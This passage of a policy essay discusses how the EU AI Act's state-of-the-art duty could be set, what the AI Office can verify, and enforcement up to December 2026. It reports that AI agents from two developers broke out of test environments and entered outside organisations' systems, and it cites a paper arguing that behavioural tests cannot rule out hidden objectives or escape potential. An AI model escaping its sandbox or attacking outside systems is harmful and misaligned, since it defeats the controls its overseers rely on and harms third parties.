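Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to determine which measures count as state of the art, how to settle competing claims or when to raise expectations. The most detailed proposal for doing so is *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026), a memo that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in April. It treats the state of the art as the product of a process. If the state of the art has to go beyond what providers accept, their acceptance cannot establish it. It has to be established through scientific discussion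 among a wider group that includes academics, civil society and independent experts.

Anyone may advance the forefront in this way, as long as the claim is robust. The summary by The Future Society (2026), the think tank where Oueslati works, gives peer review, independent reproduction and structured consultation of experts as ways of showing this. A measure would then have to meet three criteria:

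- Availability: providers can technically adopt it. A company may keep part of a method secret if publishing it would be dangerous or would make it useless.
- Proportionality: it strikes the best balance between effectiveness and burden. If the risk is high or uncertain, more expensive measures are justified.
- Verifiability: outsiders can examine the claim, which means documented methods and, for experiments, results that others can reproduce.

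The process starts with monitoring to find gaps in existing measures. Companies, researchers or anyone else then develop remedies and send the evidence to the AI Office. The AI Office decides whether a measure meets the criteria, with help from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts where necessary, and announces the new state of the art. To make this work, Eder and colleagues want the AI Office to issue guidance on judging effectiveness, open secure channels for evidence and keep a register of current state-of-the-art measures. They also want it to give the panel a formal role in disputes and regularly consult existing expert networks.

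In the example, Alder's secret test would not be state of the art, because nobody outside could examine it. It would become state of the art once the AI Office had looked at the outside laboratory's results and announced that it was. Birch would then know the date from which it had to use the new test, which is an improvement on the GDPR.

An official process is also slower. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront and does not require an authority to have recognised it. If companies may wait for the AI Office's announcement, the duty lags behind research by however long the announcement takes, and AI models change a good deal in six months. Eder and colleagues could reply that companies would wait even longer without any process, because no one could tell them they were late.

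The register is the most debatable part. A register kept by the regulator would have far more authority than a private list such as TeleTrusT's, and a company that used every method on it would be hard to fine. The register could therefore become a ceiling for evaluations, as Britain's 1972 noise code did for knitting mills. Much depends on whether the AI Office would treat it as a list of examples or as the whole duty, and on how quickly the office would remove old entries.

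The proportionality criterion may also weaken the standard, because a company could accept that a test is at the forefront but argue that it is too expensive for what it adds and therefore not state of the art. The Code's definition of the state of the art does not mention cost. The chapter does apply proportionality to risk management in general, as EU law nearly always does, so some weighing of cost is probably unavoidable. But it would be clearer to decide first what the best method is and then whether a particular company may do less.

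The wider group of experts also has interests. Organisations paid to test models would help decide which tests companies must buy, and academics may favour their own methods. This is a smaller problem than letting providers decide alone, because the experts compete with one another and have to show their evidence. It is still a reason for the AI Office to record who proposed each measure.

### What the AI Office can check

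Much of the Code relies on what companies declare. A signatory sets its own risk levels, decides whether a risk is acceptable, names the attackers it defends against and chooses its outside evaluators. The AI Office sees more than the public. It receives the company's unredacted framework within five business days, and normally has a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. That report must include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see what the test looked like.

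The evaluators must be financially independent of the company, and those who monitor a model after its release can publish their findings after a wait of at most 30 business days, except in special cases. A company that fails to find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a 20-day public call, may go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

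Some of the declarations may be impossible to check. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that nobody can establish from a model's behaviour and documentation alone that it has no hidden objectives or that its potential for escaping control is limited. Outsiders can use the same evidence to verify narrower claims, such as how a model handles a specified set of inputs. The paper grades 21 laws and codes on this basis and places the EU Code in the middle category. It checked only four of the 21 against their original texts, and the Code was not one of them, so the grade deserves less weight than the argument. If the argument is right, better state-of-the-art tests would still leave the most serious claims unproven.

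Officials also need access and expertise. In May 2026, before the AI Office had its enforcement powers, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model for cyber security. By then the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute, which enforces no law, had tested Mythos directly. A year earlier, the Code's chairs had cited the institute as an example of how to recruit, because it used head-hunters and paid much more than governments usually do. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team for the Act to 200.

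### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum. If a company believes the AI Office would impose a fine that large, it could do more than a vague duty is likely to require, as Firm A did in the earlier example.

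The first cases came in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and, at the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Officials told Reuters that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026).

In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the office asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks about compliance. A company must answer by a deadline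 and risks a fine for incorrect or misleading information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model.

On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) she admits that the Commission learned of some cases from the press, and says that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Even honest companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed, which weakens any system based on self-reporting.

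Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all, since the models were still in testing. According to a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Act exempts some research before a product goes on sale, but Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development. Signatories of the Code have also promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The companies have therefore accepted more than the narrowest reading of the Act would require, at least for models they go on to sell.

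OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied to the Commission's requests by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission had not fined any provider of a general-purpose model by then.

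If proceedings open, they may reveal little about what counts as state-of-the-art security. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic's models reached the internet because a testing partner had set up the environment wrongly, while OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw in internal software. The Anthropic case is a failure of basic care, like those behind most of the early GDPR fines. The OpenAI case is harder, because the AI Office would have to decide what a careful developer should have done about a flaw that nobody had found. The Code lists sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems, among its security measures, but does not specify how strong they must be.
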